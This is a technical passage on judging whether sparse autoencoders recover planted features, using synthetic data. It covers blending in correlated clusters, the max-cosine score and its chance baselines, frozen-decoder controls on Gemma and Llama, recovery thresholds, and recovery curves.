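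An SAE with a latent for every feature can also blend features if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* shows this with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature fired on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average, and feature 0 tended to fire with each of the others. An SAE allowed two active latents on average learned all five features. Another SAE, allowed only 1.8, started from the correct solution, but training moved it away. Its latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a positive component of feature 0 but no component of each other's features. The components of feature 0 were negative when it was negatively correlated with the other features.

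A larger version had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An SAE with 11 active latents learned the features exactly. When only 5 latents could be active, every latent was a mixture of features, but many were still correct when 18 could be active.

Training goes wrong because it optimises reconstruction, and the mixed SAE reconstructed better than an SAE built from the planted features. With both limited to 5 active latents, the mixed SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the correct one. Raising the limit later didn't fully correct the latents. SAEs that started with 2 active latents and moved gradually to 11 still ended up with many incorrect latents, whereas those that started at 20 and came down learned the right ones.

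The sparsity penalty can also favour blends. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) used two sets of two features, which can be thought of as two colours and two shapes. Every input had one feature from each set. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, placing the members of each set opposite each other, so that colours lay along one axis and shapes along the other. The team then trained five SAEs for each setting on the compressed activations.

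Most of the SAEs learned diagonals (composed pairs such as "green circle"). When the two features in an input always had equal strength, only one of the five SAEs at the main setting found any planted features. A scan over two orders of magnitude in learning rate and penalty found only one setting with a mostly correct solution. When the two features' strengths were independent, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly.

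Some commenters disputed that this was a failure. One pointed out that the same data could have come from a different choice of planted directions, so the SAE could not determine from the data which directions the experimenters had used. Another noted that the diagonals incur a lower L1 penalty, which is the effect Dalili and Mahdavi describe. These objections are good for data in which every input is a pair, but weaker for a further variant in which 75% of inputs contained only one feature and so showed the planted directions individually. More SAEs found the planted features in that variant, but not reliably.

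In this experiment the MMCS would have shown the problem, since a perfect diagonal has a cosine of only 0.71 with each of its two features. But if the two features had a cosine of 0.8 with each other, an even blend of them would score 0.95. In the discussion under the post, one of the authors raised a similar concern about the 2022 Conjecture report, whose measures mostly average over all features and so wouldn't show what happens to a few very strongly correlated ones.

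### How far this evidence carries over to clusters

None of these toy experiments planted siblings with similar directions. They varied which features fire together, so they support blending in clusters only indirectly. Correlated firing and similar directions can have opposite effects. In the hedging experiments, perpendicular features that tend not to fire together led to negative components, whereas the error calculation above favours a positive blend of siblings that never fire together, because their directions are similar. When siblings fire together, both effects favour a blend. In the extreme case where all ten always fire together with equal strength, their sum lies exactly along the mean direction, and one latent reconstructs it without error.

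Training doesn't always find the blend that minimises the loss. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on data with nested features, some of which fire only when others do. For two such features, the exact optimum of the sparse-coding objective merges them. None of the 200 SAEs merged features or recovered the full planted set. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly with about ten times as many active latents as there were active features, and the median best cosine was between 0.5 and 0.7. The runs covered only 10 of the 165 planned combinations of settings, so merging may still occur in the others, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a trained SAE will look like the mean-direction dictionary.

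In one experiment, *SynthSAEBench* varied how much the feature directions overlap, but not how they cluster. It kept the number of planted features fixed and changed the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, which by its formula lowers nearest-neighbour similarity from about 0.25 to 0.1. As overlap increased, most SAE designs explained less of the variance. MP-SAEs explained more, but their latents matched the planted features less well. So at least one design can use overlapping directions to improve reconstruction without learning the features, even at similarities far below 0.8.

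Planted directions taken from a real model could provide a more direct test. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) took its directions from an SAE trained on the language model Gemma-3-270M to make the geometry more realistic, but it kept only directions with pairwise cosines below 0.2, which removed any close siblings before the experiment began.

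## Chance baselines for clustered directions

An MMCS of 0.82 or 0.906 is hard to judge without knowing what a useless dictionary would score on the same data. Random directions are the usual stand-in for such a dictionary and give a well-defined baseline, but that baseline does not account for clustering.

### The best of many random cosines

Suppose the learned directions are independent and uniform on the sphere. The cosine z between one of them and a fixed planted feature then has the density

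f(z) = Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d−1)/2)) · (1 − z²)^((d−3)/2)

for z between −1 and 1, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives this formula as the baseline for comparing text embeddings. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1/√d, which is 0.10 in 100 dimensions and 0.036 in 768.

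In 768 dimensions, more than 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within three standard deviations of zero, or ±0.108, and the paper uses this threshold as its criterion for significance. The threshold is reasonable for a single pair, but MMCS takes the largest of L cosines for each feature. Among 4,096 random latents, about five will have a cosine above 0.108 with any given feature, and more than 99% of the time at least one will.

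If F is the cumulative distribution of one cosine, the largest of L independent cosines is below t with probability F(t)^L. The baseline b is the mean of this largest cosine. A common shortcut uses the approximation that the chance of a cosine above t falls off roughly like exp(−dt²/2). Setting L · exp(−dt²/2) = 1, so that about one of the L latents has a cosine above t, gives t = √(2 ln L / d).

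| Dimensions d | Latents L | One cosine, typical size | Rule √(2 ln L / d) | Exact mean of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 4,096 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 3,200 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

The rule's estimate is too high in every row. In 100 dimensions, most of the error comes from a slowly varying factor that the rule drops from the tail of the normal distribution. Keeping that factor lowers the estimate from 0.40 to 0.36. The rest comes from treating the cosine as normally distributed, although it can't exceed 1 and so has a thinner tail. In eight dimensions, the size of Xiao and Wilson's toy model, the rule is useless. The exact value is easy to compute numerically, so there is little reason to use the rule. With absolute cosines, each latent can match a feature direction or its opposite, which raises the baseline to about 0.36 in 100 dimensions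 and 0.14 in 768.

*Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (2014) quotes a similar-looking limit, √(1 − e^(−4β)), for the largest cosine among all pairs of n random vectors in d dimensions. (It prints β as n/e^d, presumably a misprint for (ln n)/d.) For 3,200 vectors in 100 dimensions, the limit is 0.53. This would be much too high as a baseline for MMCS, because it is the maximum over about five million pairs, while MMCS compares each planted feature with only 3,200 latents.

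The baseline grows very slowly with the number of directions, as does the overlap between random planted features. In 768 dimensions, increasing the number of random latents a hundredfold from 4,096 raises the baseline only from 0.13 to 0.17.

Researchers also use random directions as a control when the true features are unknown. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) compares the cosines between pairs of latents in SAEs trained on language models with the cosines between vectors with independent normal entries, whose directions are uniformly distributed. Pairs of trained latents were slightly more likely to have high cosines.

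### Clustering does not move the random baseline

Take any planted feature v_i and any fixed unit vector e. Some rotation R turns v_i into e. Rotations preserve inner products, so

max_j (v_i · w_j) = max_j (R v_i · R w_j) = max_j (e · R w_j)

The rotated dictionary R w_1, …, R w_L has the same distribution as the original because uniform directions have no preferred axis. The best cosine of v_i therefore has the same distribution as the best cosine of e, so its mean is b for every feature. MMCS is the average of N such values, and the mean of an average is the average of the means, even when the values depend on each other. The expected MMCS of a random dictionary is therefore b for any arrangement of planted features, even if all N are identical.

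Clustering increases the spread of the average best cosine. With 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, one feature's best cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.03. If 3,200 planted features had independent best cosines, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.0005. If the features came in 320 clusters of ten, and the best cosines within each cluster were perfectly correlated, it would be about 0.0017. When features in the same cluster have cosine 0.8 with each other, their best cosines are only partly correlated, so the true value lies in between. Even the larger value is tiny compared with the scores at issue.

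A random dictionary can't reveal when neighbours inflate a score, because random latents have no good matches for siblings to share. They score 0.13 in 768 dimensions whether or not the features have siblings. The single-member dictionary scores 0.82 and the mean-direction dictionary scores 0.906, both far above that baseline. The comparison shows that these dictionaries contain something related to the planted features, but not how many features they contain.

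### Baselines that respond to clustering

A more demanding baseline has to keep some of the structure that random directions lack. The comparison of options here uses 1,000 planted features in 1,000 dimensions, arranged as 100 mutually perpendicular clusters from the running example. On each input, four features from four different clusters fire with equal strength. Baselines that need a dictionary size use 1,000 latents. All values are calculated from these assumptions.

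| Baseline | What it holds fixed | MMCS |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random directions | Dimensions and number of latents | 0.10 |
| Random directions with the data's covariance | Also the axes along which the data vary most | 0.26 |
| Raw data samples | The data distribution itself | 0.50 |
| Best match among the other planted features | The planted directions | 0.80 |
| One mean direction per cluster | The clusters and their centres | 0.906 |

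**Covariance.** This baseline uses the same stretched Gaussian with which Korznikov and colleagues initialise learned directions. Its effect depends on how unevenly the variance is spread. Let λ_1 to λ_d be the variances along the principal axes of the data. The effective dimension is

d_eff = (λ_1 + … + λ_d)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_d²)

The effective dimension, d_eff, equals d when all the variances are the same and approaches 1 when a single axis dominates. Two directions drawn this way have a typical cosine of about 1/√d_eff, so replacing d with d_eff in the formulas for random directions gives an estimate of the baseline. In the example, nearly all the variance within a cluster lies along its shared direction, so each cluster counts for about one and a half dimensions. The effective dimension is therefore about 150 instead of 1,000, and the baseline rises from 0.10 to 0.26.

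That is still far below 0.82, because a random draw mixes the shared directions of all 100 clusters and rarely lies close to any one of them. This baseline tests whether a dictionary has learned more than the broad shape of the data, but it corrects for little of the score a feature gets when a learned direction matches another feature in its cluster.

**Data samples.** A dictionary of raw activations, rescaled to unit length, involves no learning. If four perpendicular features fire equally, the sample has a cosine of 1/√4 = 0.5 with each of them and 0.4 with their siblings. A thousand samples include nearly every feature at least once, so the score is about 0.50. The score depends heavily on sparsity. With 34 active features per input, the typical number in *SynthSAEBench*, the same calculation gives only 0.17. With one active feature, each sample is an exact planted feature, and 1,000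 samples score about 0.93, more than the mean-direction dictionary. On very sparse data, a high MMCS may therefore not be evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

**Other planted features.** For each feature v_i, the experimenter can compute b_i, its highest cosine with any other planted feature. This is the score v_i would get from a dictionary that held every planted feature except v_i. The average of b_i over all features is the nearest-neighbour similarity, here 0.80. This baseline needs no random draws, doesn't depend on L, and directly measures the score a missed feature can get from its nearest neighbour. It assumes that the dictionary learned that neighbour, so a feature whose whole cluster is missing can score well below b_i.

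The mean-direction dictionary also serves as a baseline and scores 0.906. An experimenter who planted the clusters can build it easily, but with features from a real model, someone would first have to decide where each cluster ends.

### Correcting for chance

A baseline b can be built into the score:

corrected score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

A corrected score of 0 means the dictionary does no better than the baseline, and 1 means perfect recovery. The formula comes from a simple model in which the dictionary has learned a share s of the planted features exactly and the others have an average best cosine of b. The MMCS is then s + (1−s)b, and solving for s gives the corrected score, (MMCS − b)/(1 − b). This score equals the share of features learned if the missed features average b.

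The single-member dictionary fits this model if b is the sibling baseline. One feature in ten has a cosine of 1 and the other nine have 0.8, so the corrected score is (0.82 − 0.80) / 0.20 = 0.10, which is the fraction of features recovered. The same calculation gives 1/k for any cluster size k and any ρ below 1. With the uniform random baseline of 0.10, the corrected score would be 0.80, eight times too high.

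The mean-direction dictionary doesn't fit the model because none of its matches is exact, but each is closer to its feature than a sibling would be. With b = 0.80, its corrected score is about 0.53, although it isolates no feature.

| Dictionary | Features isolated, of ten | MMCS | Corrected, b = 0.10 | Corrected, b = 0.80 | Corrected, b = 0.906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-member | 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.91 |
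| Mean-direction | 0 | 0.906 | 0.895 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Noisy complete | 10 | 0.90 | 0.889 | 0.50 | −0.06 |

The mean-direction baseline correctly gives that dictionary a score of zero, but it gives the other two negative scores, even though one of them, the noisy complete dictionary, has a latent for every feature.

No fixed baseline b below 1 can correct a wrong ranking of dictionaries, because the correction subtracts the same number from every score and divides the result by 1 − b. If dictionary A scores higher than dictionary B before the correction, it still does afterwards. The correction does make scores easier to interpret. With b = 0.80, the differences between scores become five times as large, and so do the measurement errors.

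Giving each feature its own baseline b_i can change how dictionaries rank. In the mixed data with 900 isolated features and 100 clustered ones, the dictionary that merged each cluster scored slightly higher before correction than the one with a latent at cosine 0.99 to every feature. The baseline b_i is 0 for the isolated features and 0.80 for the clustered ones. After correcting each feature separately and averaging, the merging dictionary scores 0.953 and the other 0.986, so the merging dictionary correctly ranks lower.

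Correcting each feature separately also has drawbacks. If no latent is near a cluster, each feature in the cluster has a cosine of 0 and a corrected score of −4, whereas a missed isolated feature scores 0. Setting negative scores to zero removes this imbalance. When every feature has the same b_i, as in data made up only of clusters from the running example, correcting each feature separately is the same as using a common b, and the blend still scores higher.

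### Frozen decoders on language models

A baseline doesn't have to be completely untrained. Korznikov and colleagues fix one part of an SAE at random values and train the rest, to see how much of its performance depends on learned directions. They use three versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the learned directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder and biases train.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction may move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. After each training step, any direction that has moved too far is projected back.
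- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random, while the activation threshold and the decoder train.

They trained these alongside ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using activations from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The Gemma SAEs had 73,728 latents. MMCS can't be computed without planted features, so the team used indirect tests. Sparse probing measures how well a single latent predicts a concept, such as the topic of a text. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without affecting others. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 active latents per input.

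| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, data covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In a further test, one language model wrote a description of each latent and a second one used the description to predict when the latent would be active. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90.

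The paper's claim that its baselines match fully trained SAEs is a little strong. Among the baselines, the frozen decoder has the best probing result and the soft-frozen decoder has the best editing result, so no single baseline does well on everything. Across both models, with three training runs each, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. But the gaps are often small. With the covariance-based frozen decoder as b, the trained SAE's corrected score is 0.66 for explained variance and only 0.09 for probing. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions.

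Directions drawn with the data's covariance reconstructed better than uniform ones (0.570 against 0.430), which fits the idea that they lie where the data vary most. But they aren't a safe default, because with a frozen encoder they lowered explained variance from 0.475 to 0.112, and one type of frozen-decoder run on Llama explained none of the variance.

The latents of a soft-frozen decoder can also rotate partway toward the features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given feature direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but this is the chance of exact alignment. A latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can still rotate until their cosine is 0.6 without breaking the constraint. In 100 dimensions with 3,200 latents, a feature's nearest random latent starts at a cosine of about 0.35 and could reach 0.84. On planted data of that size, a soft-frozen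 dictionary could in principle have a high MMCS, as long as different features could be matched by different latents. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner control there because its MMCS stays at the random baseline however long the encoder trains.

Tightening the constraint to 0.95, which limits a perpendicular latent to a cosine of 0.31, lowered explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691. The probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. So the concern about those two tests doesn't depend on the looser setting.

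### Degraded and perfect controls

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses controls at both ends of the scale. The three degraded controls are made from a trained SAE. Two have random weights, and one of these also has its activation threshold tuned so that as many latents fire as in the original. The third keeps the trained encoder but shuffles the decoder directions, so that each latent adds the wrong direction to the reconstruction.

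A published SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2b, was scored on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Spurious correlation removal measures how much deleting latents reduces a classifier's bias. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting latents harms the classifier's performance on one class without harming it on the others.

| Benchmark | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights, matched firing |
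|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger task set | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder doesn't affect the first three benchmarks because they use only the encoder. It wouldn't change the MMCS either, because MMCS depends only on the set of decoder directions, not on which latent each one belongs to. An SAE with a perfect MMCS could therefore have every direction attached to the wrong latent and be useless for reconstruction.

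An assumed baseline can be misleading, as the last column shows. Guessing between two equally common classes gives an accuracy of 0.50, but an SAE with random weights reaches 0.744 on sparse probing. Chanin warns that a casual user might mistake such an SAE for a weak but meaningful one.

The opposite extreme is a perfect oracle built for *SynthSAEBench*. Its latents are the first 4,096 planted features, and each fires exactly when its feature does. Any sensible benchmark should rank it first, but spurious correlation removal, at its standard setting, ranked it below 11 of the 35 SAEs trained on the same data.

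The oracle's MMCS over all 16,384 planted features would be only about 0.35, because three quarters of them have no latent and score about 0.14. A reader could easily take this for a failure, even though the dictionary is perfect for its size. Correcting with b = 0.14 gives 0.25, the true share of features that have a latent. The random baseline works here because the planted features don't cluster, so missed features score about the same as they would against random latents.

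When features are clustered and the dictionary has room for only one latent per cluster, MMCS fails the oracle test because a dictionary of exact planted features, one from each cluster, scores lower than a dictionary of the clusters' mean directions. This control is easy to add to a synthetic experiment, and it reveals the problem even if we don't know what the SAE has learned.

### When the highest possible cosine is below 1

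All these corrections assume that a good latent can reach a cosine of 1. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) describes a design in which it can't. To save storage, each decoder direction has only a few non-zero entries, in positions fixed at random before training. Mendoza-Smith points out that geometry alone biases the cosine between such a direction and a dense one downwards, even if both represent the same feature.

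The size of the bias can be calculated for a planted feature whose d entries all have the same magnitude. A latent with s non-zero entries can have a cosine similarity of at most √(s/d) with that feature. With 7 non-zero entries out of 512, one of the settings in the paper, the maximum is 0.12. With 200 it is 0.63, and it reaches 1 only when all 512 entries are non-zero.

A random dictionary can easily reach such a low ceiling. If the 7 entries have equal magnitude and random signs, one latent in 128 matches the feature in every sign. A random dictionary of 4,096 latents would contain about 32 of these, so its MMCS would already be at the ceiling and training couldn't improve it. The correction would need the true ceiling in place of the 1 in its denominator, which here would give zero divided by zero.

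Mendoza-Smith instead measures the overlap between the sets of inputs on which two latents fire, which needs its own baselines. With 7 non-zero entries, 85% of the latents had no close counterpart in ordinary SAEs. The figure was 97% for random firing patterns of the same frequency and 68% between two ordinary SAEs trained from different random starts. Most of the apparent novelty could therefore be ordinary variation between training runs.

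## Cosine thresholds for counting a feature as recovered

Many papers count recovered features instead of averaging cosines. The recovery rate is the share of planted features whose best cosine exceeds a chosen threshold τ:

recovery rate(τ) = (1/N) · (number of features i with max_j cos(v_i, w_j) > τ)

The recovery rate depends on the cosine threshold τ, so a rate of 40% does not necessarily mean that the SAE found 40% of the features. One latent can count as recovering several features when τ is low, while an SAE with slightly noisy latents scores zero if τ is too high.

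### Two common thresholds

In signal processing, where the recovery rate is called the detection rate, the usual threshold is 0.99. Chevallier, Barthélemy and Atif, in *On the Need for Metrics in Dictionary Learning Assessment*, attribute it to the 2006 paper that introduced K-SVD, a popular dictionary-learning algorithm. Later work kept this threshold. In *ℓ1-K-SVD*, Mukherjee, Basu and Seelamantula (2014) tested a variant of K-SVD designed for non-Gaussian noise. They planted 50 random atoms in 20 dimensions and counted an atom as recovered if its absolute cosine with some learned atom exceeded 0.99, which they say ensures near-accurate recovery. With only 200 training examples, their method recovered 40% of the atoms, while the two older methods recovered fewer than 20%. They also reported the average of one minus the best absolute cosine, a continuous score that readers can compare with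 the count.

A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees. The closest two of 50 random atoms in 20 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.7, so a threshold of about 0.92 is enough to stop one learned atom from matching both. A threshold of 0.99 also prevents this double counting, but it is stricter than that purpose requires and mainly ensures that atoms are recovered accurately.

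Korznikov and colleagues use a cosine threshold of 0.8, which allows an angle of up to 37 degrees, and give no reason for the choice. Their soft-frozen decoder also uses 0.8, but as a separate setting unrelated to counting features.

### When one latent can count twice

Suppose a latent w has a cosine above τ with two planted features. Its angle to each is then less than arccos τ, so the angle between the two features is less than 2 arccos τ. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, this means

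cos(v_1, v_2) > 2τ² − 1

A single latent can count as recovering both features only if they are at least this similar. The bound cannot be improved, because the direction halfway between any two more similar features counts as recovering both.

| Threshold τ | Widest angle allowed | One latent can pass for two features if their cosine exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 36.9° | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.62 |
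| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.805 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.960 |

Solving for τ gives the lowest threshold that rules out double counting when the closest features have cosine ρ:

τ = √((1 + ρ)/2)

In the running example, ρ = 0.8, so this is √0.9, or about 0.949. A threshold of 0.95 is just strict enough, but 0.94 is not.

Below that value, the number of siblings that one latent can pass for grows quickly. To pass for m siblings, a latent needs an average cosine above τ with them, and the highest average it can have is √(ρ + (1−ρ)/m), the score of their mean direction. For τ² above ρ, it follows that

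m < (1 − ρ)/(τ² − ρ)

With ρ = 0.8, one latent can count as recovering up to two siblings at τ = 0.94, three at 0.93, four at 0.92, seven at 0.91 and nineteen at 0.90. There is no limit when τ is at or below √0.8 ≈ 0.894. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 to allow for a little noise therefore raises the number of siblings one latent can match from one to nineteen.

### The example dictionaries

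The table gives the share of the ten siblings that count as recovered in each example dictionary.

| Threshold τ | Single-member | Mean-direction | Noisy complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.85 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of features isolated | 10% | 0% | 100% |

At τ = 0.90, the mean-direction dictionary counts as recovering all ten siblings, although it has only one latent and isolates none of them. The noisy complete dictionary scores zero because its cosines are exactly 0.90 and recovery requires a cosine above τ. If ties counted, it would score 100%. For τ strictly between 0.90 and 0.906, the mean-direction dictionary wrongly ranks above the noisy complete one under either rule.

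The noisy complete dictionary, which separates the features, has a cosine of 0.90 with them, while the mean-direction dictionary, which merges them, has a cosine of 0.906. Any threshold that accepts the first therefore also accepts the second, and a strict threshold such as 0.95 rejects both. To pass a threshold that rules out double counting, the noisy latents would have to be within 18 degrees of their features, but they are 26 degrees away.

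The single-member dictionary gets the correct 10% at any threshold from 0.8 up, but at exactly 0.8 this depends on the siblings having a cosine of exactly 0.8. If the experimenter draws the shared and private parts at random, the cosines scatter around 0.8, so about half of the nine missing siblings pass by chance and the rate rises to about 55%. This alone makes a threshold close to the typical similarity within clusters a bad choice.

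### A threshold computed from the planted features

Chen and colleagues avoid a fixed number. They call their recovery rate the Feature Recovery Rate, and they derive its threshold from the planted features themselves:

τ = cos(θ/3)

Here θ is the smallest angle between any two planted features. A latent counts as a match for a feature if the angle between them is less than θ/3. The stated reason is that the cones this defines around the features do not overlap, so a latent can match only one feature.

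Cones extending θ/2 from each feature would be enough for that, and they give the threshold √((1 + ρ)/2) derived above. The stricter limit of θ/3 adds a margin: a latent that passes is at most θ/3 from its own feature and at least 2θ/3 from every other, so it is at least twice as far from any other feature as from its own.

| Cosine of the closest pair | Threshold from half the angle | Threshold from a third of the angle |
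|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.806 | 0.912 |
| 0.50 | 0.866 | 0.940 |
| 0.80 | 0.949 | 0.977 |
| 0.95 | 0.987 | 0.994 |

One of their experiments, on how recovery depends on features occurring together, used 256 planted features in 48 dimensions and a threshold of 0.946. That threshold implies that the closest pair of features had a cosine of about 0.55, as one would expect of random directions. In another experiment, they planted 4,096 features in 128 dimensions and combined three of them in each input. Their own training method, which adjusts each latent's bias until the latent fires about as often as intended, reached a recovery rate close to 1, similar to TopK's. The rule would put the threshold for those data at about 0.93, so a rate near 1 is good evidence that the features have separate latents.

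The guarantee has a small gap. The rule uses the highest signed cosine between planted features, but the count uses absolute cosines, so a latent pointing away from a feature also matches it. Two nearly opposite planted features could therefore share a latent. Random directions are about as likely to have a large negative cosine as a large positive one, so the gap hardly matters for these data. It would matter if the clusters came in mirror-image pairs, and the rule should then use absolute cosines too.

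A more practical problem is that the closest pair sets the threshold for every feature. In the mixed data, with 900 isolated features and ten clusters of ten, the rule gives every feature a threshold of 0.977, although 0.866 would be enough for the isolated features on their own. An SAE that learned every isolated feature at a cosine of 0.95 would score zero on them because of clusters elsewhere in the data. Recovery rates from data sets with different closest pairs are not comparable, since the same latents can pass in one and fail in the other.

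One remedy is to give each feature its own threshold, based on its nearest-neighbour baseline b_i:

τ_i = √((1 + b_i)/2)

This still prevents one latent from counting for two features. Such a latent would have to lie within half the nearest-neighbour angle of each feature, and those two half-angles cannot add up to more than the angle between the features. In the mixed data, the threshold is 0.707 for the isolated features and 0.949 for the clustered ones. The dictionary that merges each cluster now scores 90% and the one with every latent at 0.99 scores 100%, which is the correct order. MMCS ranked them the other way round. The noisy complete dictionary still fails because its latents are too noisy for any rule of this kind.

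### What strict thresholds hide

An experiment by Chevallier and colleagues shows the drawback of a high threshold. They planted 50 atoms in 20 dimensions and generated 1,500 training signals, each a random mixture of three atoms plus Gaussian noise. The signal-to-noise ratio was 30, 20 or 10. (If these are decibels, as is usual, the noise has a tenth of the signal's power at 10.) They ran an online dictionary-learning algorithm for 25 iterations, starting from randomly chosen training signals, and ran the whole experiment 15 times.

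They tracked the detection rate at a threshold of 0.99 alongside two continuous distances. One averages the angles between atoms and their best matches in both directions, and the other is a transport distance between the two dictionaries. During the first iterations, the distances showed the dictionary improving while the detection rate stayed the same. The detection rate then rose abruptly and varied widely, as atoms close to the threshold fell on one side or the other. At a ratio of 10, the detection rate was zero, although the distances still showed improvement.

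With a threshold of 0.99, a detection rate of zero can mean that the method learned nothing, or that every learned atom has a cosine of 0.98. Noise may not fully explain the zero, though. By a rough calculation, someone who knew the true coefficients could have estimated each atom to a cosine of about 0.998 even at the highest noise level. The algorithm also had to estimate the coefficients, and its errors in doing so probably kept the atoms below 0.99. If so, the threshold detected a real shortcoming but didn't show how large it was.

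The continuous distances can also be criticised. The transport distance was about the same at all three noise levels, which Chevallier and colleagues consider a strength. But a measure of how accurately a method has learned its atoms should arguably give a worse score when the learned atoms are less accurate.

The atoms in this experiment were random, so its designers could have lowered the threshold to about 0.92 without much risk of double counting. They couldn't do this with clusters, where the allowed error is half the angle between siblings, or 18 degrees at ρ = 0.8 and 9 degrees at ρ = 0.95. In tighter clusters, ordinary training error is more likely to push a good latent below the threshold.

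### The test with 3,200 features

The synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, with 3,200 uniform features in 100 dimensions, is a good case for judging a looser threshold. Each feature was active on 0.625% of inputs in one version, while in the other the rates ranged from roughly 3 in a million to 6%, a factor of about 20,000. In both versions, about 20 features were active on a typical input, which matched the SAEs' target of 20 active latents. The strengths of the active features were drawn from a log-normal distribution.

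With equal rates, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, BatchTopK recovered only three, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none. With unequal rates, TopK recovered 43% and the other three 7–9%, though all four explained about 71% of the variance. Matryoshka found somewhat more features of medium frequency than the others but missed some of the most frequent ones. The paper states the 0.8 threshold only for the three BatchTopK features, but it presumably applies to the other figures too.

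Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because it allows exactly 20 active latents on every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the total over a batch. The stricter limit allows fewer other solutions. They don't expect the advantage to carry over to real models. On language-model activations, the baselines with frozen parts performed about as close to TopK as to the other designs.

They also ran the four designs on *SynthSAEBench*, where they reported MMCS but no recovery rate. With 100 active latents, TopK scored 0.825 and the others scored between 0.375 and 0.499. A perfect dictionary of 4,096 latents could reach only about 0.35 on that benchmark, so either the dictionaries must have been larger or the scores must have been averaged over latents.

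### How safe 0.8 is

Random matches are very unlikely in the 100-dimensional test. In d dimensions, the chance that a random direction has a cosine above τ with a given feature is at most exp(−dτ²/2), a bound that Korznikov and colleagues use for their soft-frozen decoder. For τ = 0.8 and d = 100, it is about 10⁻¹⁴, so with 3,200 random latents and 3,200 features, the chance of a single match is less than one in a million. Random matches are more likely in lower dimensions. In Xiao and Wilson's eight-dimensional toy model, 16 random latents would "recover" about 7% of the features at the same threshold.

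The closest pair of planted features has a cosine of only about 0.5, which is below the threshold, so a missed feature cannot count as recovered just because the SAE learned its neighbour exactly.

At τ = 0.8, a latent that blends two features can count as recovering both if their cosine exceeds 0.28, and a typical feature in these data has a cosine above 0.28 with about seven others. The direction halfway between a feature and its nearest neighbour has a cosine of about 0.82 with both, so a threshold of 0.8 does not strictly rule out double counting even for uniform directions. Triple counting is practically impossible, because three features would need an average pairwise cosine above 0.46. The recovery rate could therefore be too high by a factor of two at most.

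This doesn't undermine the paper's conclusions. The failing designs scored close to zero with a generous threshold, and a stricter one could only lower their scores. To reach 99.9%, TopK must have had at least 1,600 different latents that matched a feature. A threshold of 0.87 would have removed the remaining doubt and probably given much the same result.

If the 3,200 features had come in 320 clusters, as in the running example, a threshold of 0.8 would no longer be usable. An SAE with the 320 mean directions would score close to 100%. An SAE that had learned 9% of the features exactly, scattered at random over the clusters, would score near 40%. About 61% of all features would be in a cluster with at least one learned member, and with cosines scattering around 0.8, roughly half of the possible matches between a missed feature and a learned feature in the same cluster would pass. With a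 threshold of 0.75, the same SAE would score about 60%. On the uniform data, TopK scored only slightly higher than 40% after learning more than four times as many features.

### Recovery curves

No single threshold is safe for every data set, so it is better to report the recovery rate at all of them. A recovery curve does this by plotting the rate against τ from 0 to 1. It requires no new cosines, because the experimenter has already computed the best one for every feature. If none of the best cosines is negative, the area under the curve equals the MMCS, because a feature with best cosine c counts as recovered at every threshold from 0 to c. The curve therefore gives both the recovery rate and the MMCS, and it holds the same information as the histogram that readers of the 2022 Conjecture report asked for.

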